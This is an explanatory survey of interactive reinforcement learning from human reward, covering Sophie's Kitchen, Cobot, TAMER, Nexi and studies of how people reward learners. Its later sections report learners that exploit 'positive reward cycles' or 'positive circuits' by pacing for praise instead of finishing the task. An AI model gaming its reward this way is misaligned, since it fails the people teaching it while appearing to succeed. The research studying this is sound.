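# Interactive reinforcement learning: human reward during the task, and when the teacher should stay passive

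## Reward from a person and reward from the task

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches a robot or software agent and rewards or punishes it while it is still learning. This person, the teacher, might drag a mouse, pat a touch sensor or type a command. The learner usually receives only a number, called the human reward, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. Many tasks also supply a number of their own, called the environmental reward, whether or not the teacher does anything. Examples are the points in a game or a penalty for a crash.

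The learner often has two sources of instruction, the teacher and the task, and they can conflict. A teacher who is watching and able to act may sometimes do best to stay passive, which means giving no signal and letting the learner learn from the task alone. We need to know how reward changes behaviour to judge when passivity is good teaching and how a learner should interpret it.

### How reward changes behaviour

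Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action, ends up in a new state and receives a reward, which may be zero. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

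A good policy does not simply grab the biggest reward on offer at the next step. It earns a large return, the sum of all future rewards with the later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. At 0.75, a reward that comes three steps after the next one keeps about 42% of its value.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the learner can expect from taking that action there and following its policy afterwards. With accurate Q-values, choosing well is easy, since the learner only has to take the action with the highest one. But it starts with arbitrary values and has to correct them from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, corrects one value at a time. After each step it applies the rule

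Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state; it is there because Q-learning estimates what an action would be worth if the learner chose the best action from then on. The bracket is an error, namely what the step now appears to be worth minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct at once.

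### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which the player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake on its own. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another, and it can hold only one thing at a time. The bowl may be empty, hold flour, eggs or both, or contain mixed batter; the tray may be empty, full of batter or baked. There are about 10,000 states in all, with two to seven actions available in each, so Sophie has between 20,000 and 70,000 Q-values to learn.

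Thomaz (2006), in her doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, lists one of the many ways to bake the cake, which takes 28 actions, most of them fetching and putting down. The game's discount factor is 0.75, so a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be worth about 0.0004 at the first action. The reward for finishing therefore gives a beginner little guidance on its early actions.

The kitchen does give some reward before Sophie reaches the goal. Certain mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1, end the attempt and send Sophie back to the start. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier manuscript on the same game, adds a reward of −0.04 in every state except the goal to encourage efficient baking.

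The teacher gives rewards with the mouse. Dragging up grows a green bar, dragging down grows a red one, and releasing the button sends the corresponding number, from −1 to 1. The teacher can do this at any time. Sophie pauses briefly after each action to give the teacher time, but does not wait for a reward. If several rewards arrive within one cycle, only the latest counts. The teacher can also click on an object to show that the reward is about it. The experimenters recorded these clicks to study what people meant by them, but the learning algorithm applied every reward to the situation as a whole.

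Both signals enter the same update. Suppose Sophie has just tipped the flour into the bowl. Say the Q-value of that action was 0.10, and the best Q-value in the new state is 0.20. The learning rate in the game is 0.3. If the teacher does nothing, the reward is just the standing charge, −0.04, and the error is

−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.01.

The Q-value rises from 0.10 to 0.103. If instead the teacher sends 0.5, the two rewards are added together. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes the kitchen robot's reward at each step as this sum. The reward is now 0.46, the error is 0.51, and the Q-value rises to 0.253. The next time another action brings Sophie to the point of tipping in the flour, the update for that earlier action will include three quarters of the 0.253, provided no alternative at that point has a higher value. Praise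 for one step therefore also affects the values of the steps that led to it.

Sophie learns from the sum of the two rewards and cannot separate the teacher's part from the kitchen's. A full-strength reward from the teacher is 25 times the size of the kitchen's penalty for each step, so it can easily outweigh the mild incentive to keep recipes short. A +1 sent just as the eggs go into the oven would exactly cancel the penalty for that disaster. When the teacher is silent, the teacher's part is zero and Sophie learns only from the kitchen's reward.

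A Q-value affects behaviour only when the robot returns to the state that value belongs to, and as Thomaz and Breazeal point out, that can take a very long time. The teacher who praised the flour may see no sign that the praise had any effect. Adding the two rewards is only one possible design. Broekens (2011), in the short encyclopedia entry *Robot Learning from Feedback*, lists it with two others that act on the learner's value estimates instead, and judges that nobody yet knew which was best.

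### From dog training to robots

Teaching by well-timed approval is much older than the algorithms. Animal trainers call it shaping, which Knox and colleagues define as reinforcing successively better approximations of the desired behaviour. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for reward shaping, which means adding an extra reward to the environmental one to speed up learning. Roboticists adopted one form of animal shaping, clicker training, more or less directly. The trainer first pairs the sound of a clicker with a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites the animal. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer then clicks at the slightest movement of the head to the right. Once the dog does that reliably, the trainer clicks only when the body starts to turn, and so on until the dog completes a full spin and the trainer gives it the treat.

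Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent *Training of autonomous robots* applies the method to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The word "good" replaced the clicker, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaced the treat. AIBO tried behaviours close to the one it had just performed when it heard "good", and stored the behaviour as learned when it heard "Bravo". The inventors had first tried the simpler method of waiting until the robot happened to sit and then saying "sit", but the wait was too long when the robot had a large repertoire of behaviours.

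Users were also training software agents at about the same time. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program of the same name that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as changing the subject, introducing two users, starting a word game or keeping quiet. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a typed command. Hugs and spanks, both ordinary gestures in that community, counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave very few, but one gave 594, and Cobot learned to choose that user's favourite word game with a probability of 0.99. Cobot also had an older set of fixed responses, and when users sometimes rewarded those, the learning algorithm credited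 the reward to the wrong action.

Unlike Sophie, Cobot had no task with a goal and penalties independent of what people think. In 2005, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal proposed interactive reinforcement learning as a plausible way to train assistive robots through natural interaction, and described a platform for studying it, in *Real-time Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robots*. In their 2006 paper on the kitchen, they argued that most earlier systems treated a person's input like any other reward from the environment. These systems were built on the assumption that people would give rewards in the way the algorithm required, which hardly anyone had checked.

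People can also teach machines through demonstrations and preference comparisons. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task or steers the robot through it, so they must be able to do it. Someone who could never bake a cake can still give reward, because they can tell that eggs do not belong in the oven. Human reward is given during the task, whereas in the preference comparisons that companies use to train language models, people typically judge finished answers against one another and the model is trained on those judgements later. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues point out in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that a ranking shows which of several behaviours are better, but not whether any of them is good.

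### The passivity problem

When a learner receives reward from both a person and the task, three questions need answers. When would the learner learn more from the teacher's silence than from a signal? Should the teacher, the learner or the system's designer decide when the teacher stays silent? What should the learner infer from that silence?

Checkers shows why a teacher should often give feedback during the task. The usual environmental reward in checkers is correct but comes far too late. It is zero until the game ends, so a learner that loses has to work out, over many games, which of its moves caused the loss. A teacher who knows the game can punish a bad move before the learner loses any pieces. Knox and colleagues suppose that human reward generally works like this, with people rewarding an action according to what they think it will lead to. This conjecture was untested when they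 offered it, but the advantage of a teacher's feedback in checkers seems clear enough.

A teacher's reward can also do harm. Suppose Sophie picks up the flour and puts it back on the shelf without using it. The teacher, who wants Sophie to pick up the empty bowl on the shelf next, clicks on the bowl and sends +1. This is guidance, a signal about what to do next. Broekens distinguishes guidance, which comes before an action, from feedback, which comes after it. The Q-learning update does not handle guidance separately, so it credits the +1 to Sophie's last action. This makes the value of putting unused flour back on the shelf 0.3 higher than if the teacher had sent nothing. Without the reward, Sophie would have received only the standing penalty of −0.04, which is a weak signal but does not reward the detour. Most people who played the game made some version of this mistake.

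In many cases between these two, a signal from the teacher would be merely redundant. When the eggs go into the oven, the learner immediately receives a reward of −1 from the environment, so it loses very little if the teacher says nothing. As a rough rule, the teacher can add most when the environmental reward is late or missing, and least when it is immediate and clear. But this rule assumes that the teacher knows what rewards the learner is already getting from the task, and a person watching a cartoon kitchen does not see them.

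That is one reason the decision need not rest with the teacher alone. In Sophie's Kitchen, it rested mostly with the players, who could send as many rewards as they liked or none. In active learning, another branch of machine learning, the algorithm decides, and it asks a person for help only on the examples where an answer would be most useful. Designers also decide a good deal in advance, often without presenting it as a decision about teaching. For example, the pause after each of Sophie's actions invites players to comment on every one.

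What silence means depends on the teacher's habits. When a dog trainer stops clicking for a turn of the head, it means that the turn is no longer enough. When someone gives no reward because they have gone to answer the phone, the zero is not a judgment of the learner's behavior. In LambdaMOO, silence tended to mean contentment. Isbell and colleagues found that two of Cobot's most dedicated trainers gave less and less feedback as the program came to behave the way they wanted. The average reward per step, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months even as Cobot was learning what those two users liked.

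## How people use a reward button

If the teacher decides when to stay passive, it matters a lot how people use a reward button when nobody tells them how often to press it. Thomaz and colleagues believed their study of Sophie's Kitchen was the first to report how people teach a reinforcement learner.

### The first Sophie's Kitchen study

The eighteen participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were hardly typical of the public. The experimenters told them that they could only send Sophie "feedback messages" with the mouse, and could not give orders or carry out any of the actions themselves. Each player trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the recipe Sophie could complete alone, and paid the player between $5 and $10 according to the result.

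Of the 18 people who took part, one failed to teach Sophie the task, and a software error interrupted four others on the first day. Some analyses therefore cover only the 13 who finished, while the analyses of overall reward behaviour cover all 18. Thomaz and colleagues do not always state which group a result covers. The count of people who gave guidance includes all 18, but comparisons between early and late training probably include only the 13, since they need a complete session.

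Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, most players also used them for guidance. To measure this, Thomaz and colleagues looked for times when Sophie was facing the shelf and the player clicked on an empty bowl or tray there to send a positive reward. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so they took the reward to mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players sent rewards like this. For eight players, fewer than half of the rewards about objects were for the object Sophie had last used. This was partly due to the interface, because clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it, so the result may overstate how much guidance people would give through a plain button with nothing to click on.

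Many players stopped giving these object rewards as the session went on, apparently because they noticed that the rewards had no effect. Several said in interviews that clicking on objects did not seem to work, and the algorithm did not use those clicks.

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave mostly praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement does not fully explain the high share of praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which the study could not separate. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and a number of them said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

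### Rising feedback in the kitchen, falling feedback in LambdaMOO

Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average. The rate rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many players were sending one or more rewards per action. Some of these rewards had no effect, because only the latest reward in each cycle counts. Thomaz and colleagues do not report the rate for the last quarter. They had expected the rate to fall during a session as people got used to the job, based on an early paper about Cobot, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001).

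The interviews suggest why the rate rose. Players said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it immediately. Sophie's progress tends to look sudden because it shows only when Sophie starts again after a failure. Thomaz and colleagues point out that the algorithm benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so the increase comes at a poor time for learning.

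Cobot's users, by contrast, gave little feedback. Of the 254 who ever trained it, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer, and two of its keenest trainers gave less and less. The very different settings may explain this. Cobot's users had come to chat, and it broke into their conversations. The kitchen players had come to train a robot, and their pay depended on how well it did. Sophie also paused after each action, and since the players had nothing else to do, they were likely to give feedback then.

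The learners also had different goals. Sophie had to complete a recipe, so players could see progress, while Cobot had to learn its users' tastes, which could change. Isbell and colleagues observed that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty highly and that a popular feature could become an irritant, so some of the decline in feedback may reflect boredom rather than satisfaction. Satisfaction is still the better guess for the two keen trainers, but two people are a weak basis for a general rule.

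The most important difference is probably when the observations stopped. The kitchen players ended the session themselves when they thought Sophie had been trained enough, while Cobot's users kept interacting with the program for months. If people stop praising a learner once it has mastered its task, the kitchen study could hardly have detected it, because the session was over by then. The rise and the fall in reward may be two stages of the same pattern, although neither study followed the same teachers through both.

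People also stay silent during training. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves in videos of Pac-Man, with one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond. The volunteers were silent 30% of the time on average. They may have been content, undecided or distracted, and Cederborg and colleagues tested several ways for a learner to interpret the silence.

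### Reward as a message

Why a teacher stops giving feedback depends on what the teacher thinks reward does. People may use reward as reinforcement, something the learner wants and will act to get more of, or as communication, to tell the learner that an action was right or wrong. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a task that distinguishes these two uses, and a longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), extends the experiments.

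Participants train a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should reach the house by the path and keep out of the garden. After each move, the participant responds on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 is "a mild but uncomfortable shock", −0.5 is a scolding, 0 is doing nothing, 0.5 is "Good dog!" and 1 is "a few delicious treats".

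Suppose the teacher praises every correct move with 0.5 and scolds every wrong one with −0.5. The dog goes up, up and right along the path and gets three praises. It then turns down into the garden and takes another step down, for two scoldings. Finally it steps left, out of the garden and back to the start, and gets a praise for leaving. The loop has brought it

4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A learner that treats the rewards as messages about which moves are right can work out the route and walk into the house. But if the learner maximizes total reward and gives later rewards enough weight, it can earn more by going round again. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of rewards as incentives would avoid creating one by praising less along the way or punishing detours more heavily.

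In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 dogs, which together made every possible move once. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one positive reward cycle. Thirty-five of them judged that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so a belief that scolding outweighs praise does not explain the cycles. Another experiment, with 80 people, tested whether the wording of the scale mattered. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and half only spoken ones. The two groups created cycles about equally often.

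Only 15 of the original 39 clearly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. This is even worse for a learner that maximizes reward, because the dog can keep collecting praise by pacing back and forth. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, praise of 0.5 at every step forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 2. Walking straight to the house earns three praises and a treat worth 1, a total of only about 1.58 after discounting.

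These participants did not show the positive bias seen in the kitchen. Their average response was −0.03, as expected from even-handed teachers, since half of the 24 moves end in the garden. They had to respond to every move before continuing, whereas the kitchen players chose which actions to comment on. The extra praise in the kitchen may therefore come partly from players not responding to mistakes, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

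Ho and colleagues also examined what happens to praise after the learner has mastered the task, which the kitchen study could not do. Forty-one people trained a single dog for 13 simulated days. Unknown to them, the dog followed a script in which it improved over the first four days and then made no mistakes for seven. Praise for correct steps along the path shrank slowly and steadily, but on day 12 it still stood at about 0.43, not far below "Good dog!". In a shorter version with only two perfect days, it was 0.65. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability tracked its true ability very closely, so they knew how well it was doing. The 2015 paper suggests that some teachers were trying to "wean" the learner off rewards.

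A teacher with a real button might stop praising sooner, because not pressing it takes no effort. In these experiments, participants had to submit a response even to do nothing, which took as much effort as praising. Cobot's users could avoid typing a command by not giving feedback.

In the last set of experiments, the learners actually learned from people's responses. Three studies, with 180 people in each, compared learners that interpreted reward as a message with several kinds that maximized it, including a version of Q-learning. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but could reliably teach the full route to the house only to the learners that interpreted reward as a message. The others collected praise along the path without entering the house. They were capable of learning the task, since a simulated teacher that gave a large reward at the house and punished detours taught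 every type of learner. But people did not reduce the rewards that the learners were exploiting, and in one study the learners best at exploiting praise received slightly more of it. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy made little difference.

This is a serious problem for a reward maximizer like Sophie, because praise for each good step can teach it to repeat the steps without finishing the cake. A large environmental reward for finishing might counteract this, but the dogs' only reward came from the teacher, and Ho and colleagues left combining the two kinds of reward to future work. Their participants also had no reason to hold back and let the learner work from the task alone, so the experiments do not show whether people would.

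The evidence that people's rewards work badly for a learner that maximizes reward is stronger than the evidence about what people mean by them. Neither hypothesis predicted the behavior of the 16 people who praised every step on the path. Ten simulated days may also be too few for a teacher to realize that a dog is pacing up and down for praise. The communicative account has some support from outside this task. In the experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to work as well as harmful ones.

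### Verdicts or instructions

A button that only lets people approve or disapprove may suit them badly if they want to give the learner other information. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared this kind of feedback with guidance, which they call informative advice. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning watched an agent attempt Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Ten students could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next. All of them had heard the best strategy beforehand, had half a second to respond at each step, and could choose to do nothing.

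The guidance was correct almost twice as often as the verdicts. This difference is far too large to be chance, but delays in the teacher's response may explain much of it. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so an instruction to go left that arrives one step late is probably still right. A late "wrong" is applied to the car's latest action instead of the one the teacher meant, and an untrained car switches actions constantly. Guidance might lose some of this advantage in the kitchen, where the correct action usually changes at each step.

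Students who gave guidance also intervened at more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and at nearly twice the share of the steps available to them (p = 0.11). The share is the fairer measure of willingness to help because the sessions varied in length, but the difference in share is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant by setting their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of one of their own questionnaire results. Each group had only ten people, so the claim that people keep helping for longer when they can give guidance needs a larger test.

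Like the kitchen players, the students who gave verdicts could stay silent. They showed a similar positive bias, with approvals making up 66.22% of their verdicts.

### Ratings that shift

Designers who do ask for verdicts must also choose between good or bad (binary feedback) and a rating on a scale (scalar feedback). A scale can convey how good an action was, but many researchers have distrusted it as noisy. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 online workers, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers judged each clip good or bad, and half rated it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred.

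Workers who gave binary feedback agreed with their earlier judgement 76.3% of the time. Those who used a scale from 0 to 10 repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time. Two numbers picked at random from the scale would be that close only about 40% of the time, whereas two random binary judgements would agree half the time. By this measure the scale is no less consistent than binary feedback, and people took no longer to use it.

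The raw ratings need processing before a learner can use them, because a 6 may be praise from one person and a complaint from another. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, sorts each teacher's ratings into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new one in whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart. Ratings towards the outer end of a group count for more, and those near the other group count for less. When the groups overlap, STEADY moves borderline ratings from one to the other.

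Yu and colleagues then trained a separate robot model on each worker's feedback, using TAMER, an algorithm that learns from human reward alone. They scored each model by the environmental reward it earned, which could range from −50 to 14. Ratings on a scale produced better models than binary feedback only after STEADY had processed them. Models trained on the processed ratings scored 4.22 points higher on average than models trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 points higher than models trained on the raw ratings.

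Teachers changed how they gave both kinds of feedback, even when the robot's behavior stayed the same. When 90 workers rated the same clips twice in a session of about half an hour, 74 noticeably changed their average rating. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher.

Teachers might raise their standards when the learner does improve. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) argue that people reward exploration early in training but later penalize the same behaviour because they expect the agent to head for its goal. They used recordings of 50 people who had rated agents on a continuous scale during three games, for five or ten minutes per game. Their plots show that similar stretches of behaviour received widely different ratings, most clearly in the two longer games. This establishes that people were inconsistent, but the plots do not show when in the session each person gave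 each rating, so they cannot distinguish rising standards from wandering attention. Ji and Chen also mention fatigue as a source of noise, but did not measure it.

Their remedy does not depend on the cause. It compares only ratings that a person gave within the same five seconds, on the assumption that standards barely change in that time, and treats very small differences as ties. If a teacher's standards have risen, a learner that uses the raw ratings may receive a lower reward for an action that it now performs better.

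## Learning from human reward alone

Sophie's algorithm maximized total reward, and Ho and colleagues found that people could not reliably teach a whole route to learners of that kind. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner instead treats each reward as a judgment of what it has just done. It predicts the reward each possible action would bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone tried this on Tetris in *TAMER* (2008) and extended it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) to tasks in which actions come too fast for a person to judge one at a time.

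### From a button press to an action

TAMER does not use the environmental reward, so the teacher alone decides what counts as good behaviour, even in a game that has a score.

Delay is the first difficulty. In Mountain Car the agent chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and people need at least 200 milliseconds to respond to what they see. By the time the teacher presses a key, the car is already doing something else. Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single recent action, and since they cannot know which one, they work out a probability for each candidate from the time people take to react. For Mountain Car they treat every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The credit of an action is the probability that the delay falls in the interval when that action was under way:

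credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

where f is the probability density of the delay. Suppose the teacher presses the +1 key 0.05 seconds after the car's current action began. The press then divides up as follows.

| When the action was under way (seconds before the press) | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 (current action) | 0 | 0 |
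| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The credits add up to 1, and the two latest actions get none, because nobody could have reacted to them yet.

Next, a regression model learns to predict the reward from a description of the state and the action. Say the model predicts 0.2 for each of the two actions with a credit of 0.375, and 0 for the earliest one. Weighted by credit, its prediction for this press is 0.15, so the error is 0.85. If the model stored a separate number for every pair of state and action, and each update corrected a fifth of the error, split by credit, the three predictions would rise by 0.064, 0.064 and 0.043. In the real system, similar situations share weights, so praise at one position and speed also raises the predictions for nearby positions and speeds that the car has not yet reached.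 Sophie, by contrast, had to learn each of its thousands of Q-values separately.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The predictions only need to rank the actions correctly. TAMER agents usually don't explore at random, because a teacher who dislikes an action can punish it until the agent predicts a higher reward for another action and tries that instead.

To see why this amounts to a discount factor of 0, put γ = 0 into the Q-learning rule. The term for the next state vanishes, leaving

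Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − Q(s, a) ]

so the Q-value becomes a running estimate of the reward for that one action in that state. This is exactly what TAMER's model predicts. Knox and Stone defend such short-sightedness by arguing that the teacher has already done the looking ahead, as with the bad move in checkers, so the learner has no need to add up future rewards as well. It also makes the problem much easier, since the algorithm only has to spread credit over a fraction of a second instead of a whole game. The drawback is that the teacher must show the agent what to do in every kind of situation and cannot simply reward it for arriving at the goal.

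The original algorithm makes no update when the teacher sends nothing. Knox and Stone reason that the teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent already behaves well. In some of their later experiments, the model updated after every step, and a step without reward counted as an example with a reward of 0. If the teacher gradually stops praising a mastered action, its predicted reward stays the same under the original rule but drifts towards 0 under the later one. The agent then keeps choosing that action only while the predicted rewards for the alternatives are lower.

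### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. For each falling piece, the agent chose a landing place from a list, using features such as column heights and the number of holes. Pieces fell slowly enough for the trainers to judge each placement, so the algorithm did not have to spread credit over several actions. After two practice runs, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score.

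| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Despite its very large early lead, TAMER finishes far behind. Knox and Stone suspect that its small corrections of constant size limited its final performance. They also suggest that a simple weighted sum of features may be good enough to describe a strong way of playing but not a person's rewards. They tested neither idea. The teachers may also have limited it, since a TAMER agent learns what good play is only from them.

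Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the amount of reward had already dropped sharply after the third, although game length stayed about the same. The trainers said they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. They therefore went silent partly because they had given up, and a learner that interpreted silence as satisfaction would treat 66 lines as good enough.

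The results were closer in Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, and the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Both versions received an environmental reward of −1 per step. One was tuned to do well over the first three attempts and the other to do well over all 20. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

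Tuning Sarsa took at least fifty rounds of trial and error that aren't counted in its score, so the comparison, if anything, favors Sarsa. Still, Knox and Stone conclude that a well-tuned learner with an environmental reward will usually perform better in the end if it can make enough attempts. That is generally possible in a simulator, but a physical robot may wear out or a car may crash first.

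### Five behaviours for Nexi

Robots have delays of their own. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot at the MIT Media Lab. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it chose based on the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with buttons for +1 and −1. A third button switched learning off so that the trainer could watch what Nexi had learned without accidentally teaching it.

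Knox taught Nexi five behaviours without changing the algorithm. It learned to approach the object, to stop about two feet from it, to turn away from it, to throw a "tantrum" by turning from side to side whenever the object was not in front of it, and to move as if the object repelled its back. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training. Each of the others took between five and ten, but by then Knox had half a day's more practice and a better teaching strategy.

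Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer was judging a different action or situation from the one the algorithm had registered. When Nexi changed actions, its wheels took a moment to respond, so the trainer could still be judging the old movement after the algorithm had moved on. Longer actions, of 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, reduced this problem. More often, the object left the range of the tracking cameras without the trainer noticing. Nexi then kept acting on the object's last known position, and the algorithm matched the trainer's rewards to the wrong situation. After the experimenters added an alarm for lost tracking, the trainer successfully taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions.

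A teacher in this position would do better to say nothing until the object is back in view, and the alarm signals when to wait. The trial had only one trainer, who had also designed the system, so it shows that such teaching is possible but not that ordinary users would manage it.

### How praise can keep a learner from its goal

TAMER avoids the loops of praise in which Ho and colleagues' simulated dogs got stuck, because a learner with a discount factor of 0 has no interest in collecting rewards later. A more far-sighted learner does. Take an agent one step away from its goal, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. It can finish, which earns +1 and ends the episode. Or it can step back, which earns a mild −0.2, and then step forward again, which earns +0.8 because the teacher approves of a move towards the goal. With a discount factor of γ, going back and forth forever is worth

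(−0.2 + 0.8γ) / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 0.52 / 0.19, or about 2.74, far more than finishing. Looping is worth more at any discount factor above about 0.77. At Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the loop is worth 0.91, slightly less than finishing.

If the teacher gives no reward for the step forward, the loop earns only the −0.2, and finishing is better than looping at every discount factor. A harsher punishment for stepping back would also work, but at γ = 0.9 it would have to be harsher than −0.53. However, withholding the reward for the step forward would hurt a TAMER agent. After stepping back, the agent gives no weight to the +1 two steps ahead, so without the +0.8 it may have no reason to prefer the right direction. Whether the teacher should praise the step forward therefore depends on the learner's discount factor, which a teacher can hardly be expected to know.

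Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit. They noticed that every earlier system for learning from human reward had discounted future reward unusually heavily. Cobot, for example, used a discount factor of 0.7, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Because people tend to praise more than they punish, Knox and Stone suspected that positive circuits were the reason, and they ran six experiments on the problem.

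One of these reused the Mountain Car data from 2009. Knox and Stone had a model of each of the 19 trainers' rewards, and gave each model to a reinforcement learner as a fixed reward function, at discount factors from 0 to 1. The learners had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each. All 19 ended with the worst possible performance at a factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted human reward at a factor of 1 than at 0, so they were succeeding at the algorithm's objective while failing at the task. But the trainers had given those rewards to short-sighted agents, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

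In a further experiment, online workers trained the agents live. A robot had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The workers had one key for reward and one for punishment, and could use them as they liked. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned a model of the worker's rewards as TAMER does, then planned over the whole maze with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after five arrivals at the water or 300 steps. Knox and Stone removed unusable sessions, which left 42 workers.

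The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents reached the goal all five times. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), and 0.9 was also worse than 0 (p = 0.03), but the experiment was too small to show whether 0.7 differed from 0. Thirty-five of the 42 workers created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they rewarded. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the agents that did, although one would normally expect better-performing agents to receive more praise.

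Some workers seem to have adapted their rewards to the discount factor. All of those training with a factor of 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most of those at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One worker in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Punishing everything is a sound strategy in this maze, since the agent can limit its punishment by reaching the exit quickly. It would be a poor general rule for teaching, because it works only if every way of ending the task is good.

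### Making the goal a doorway

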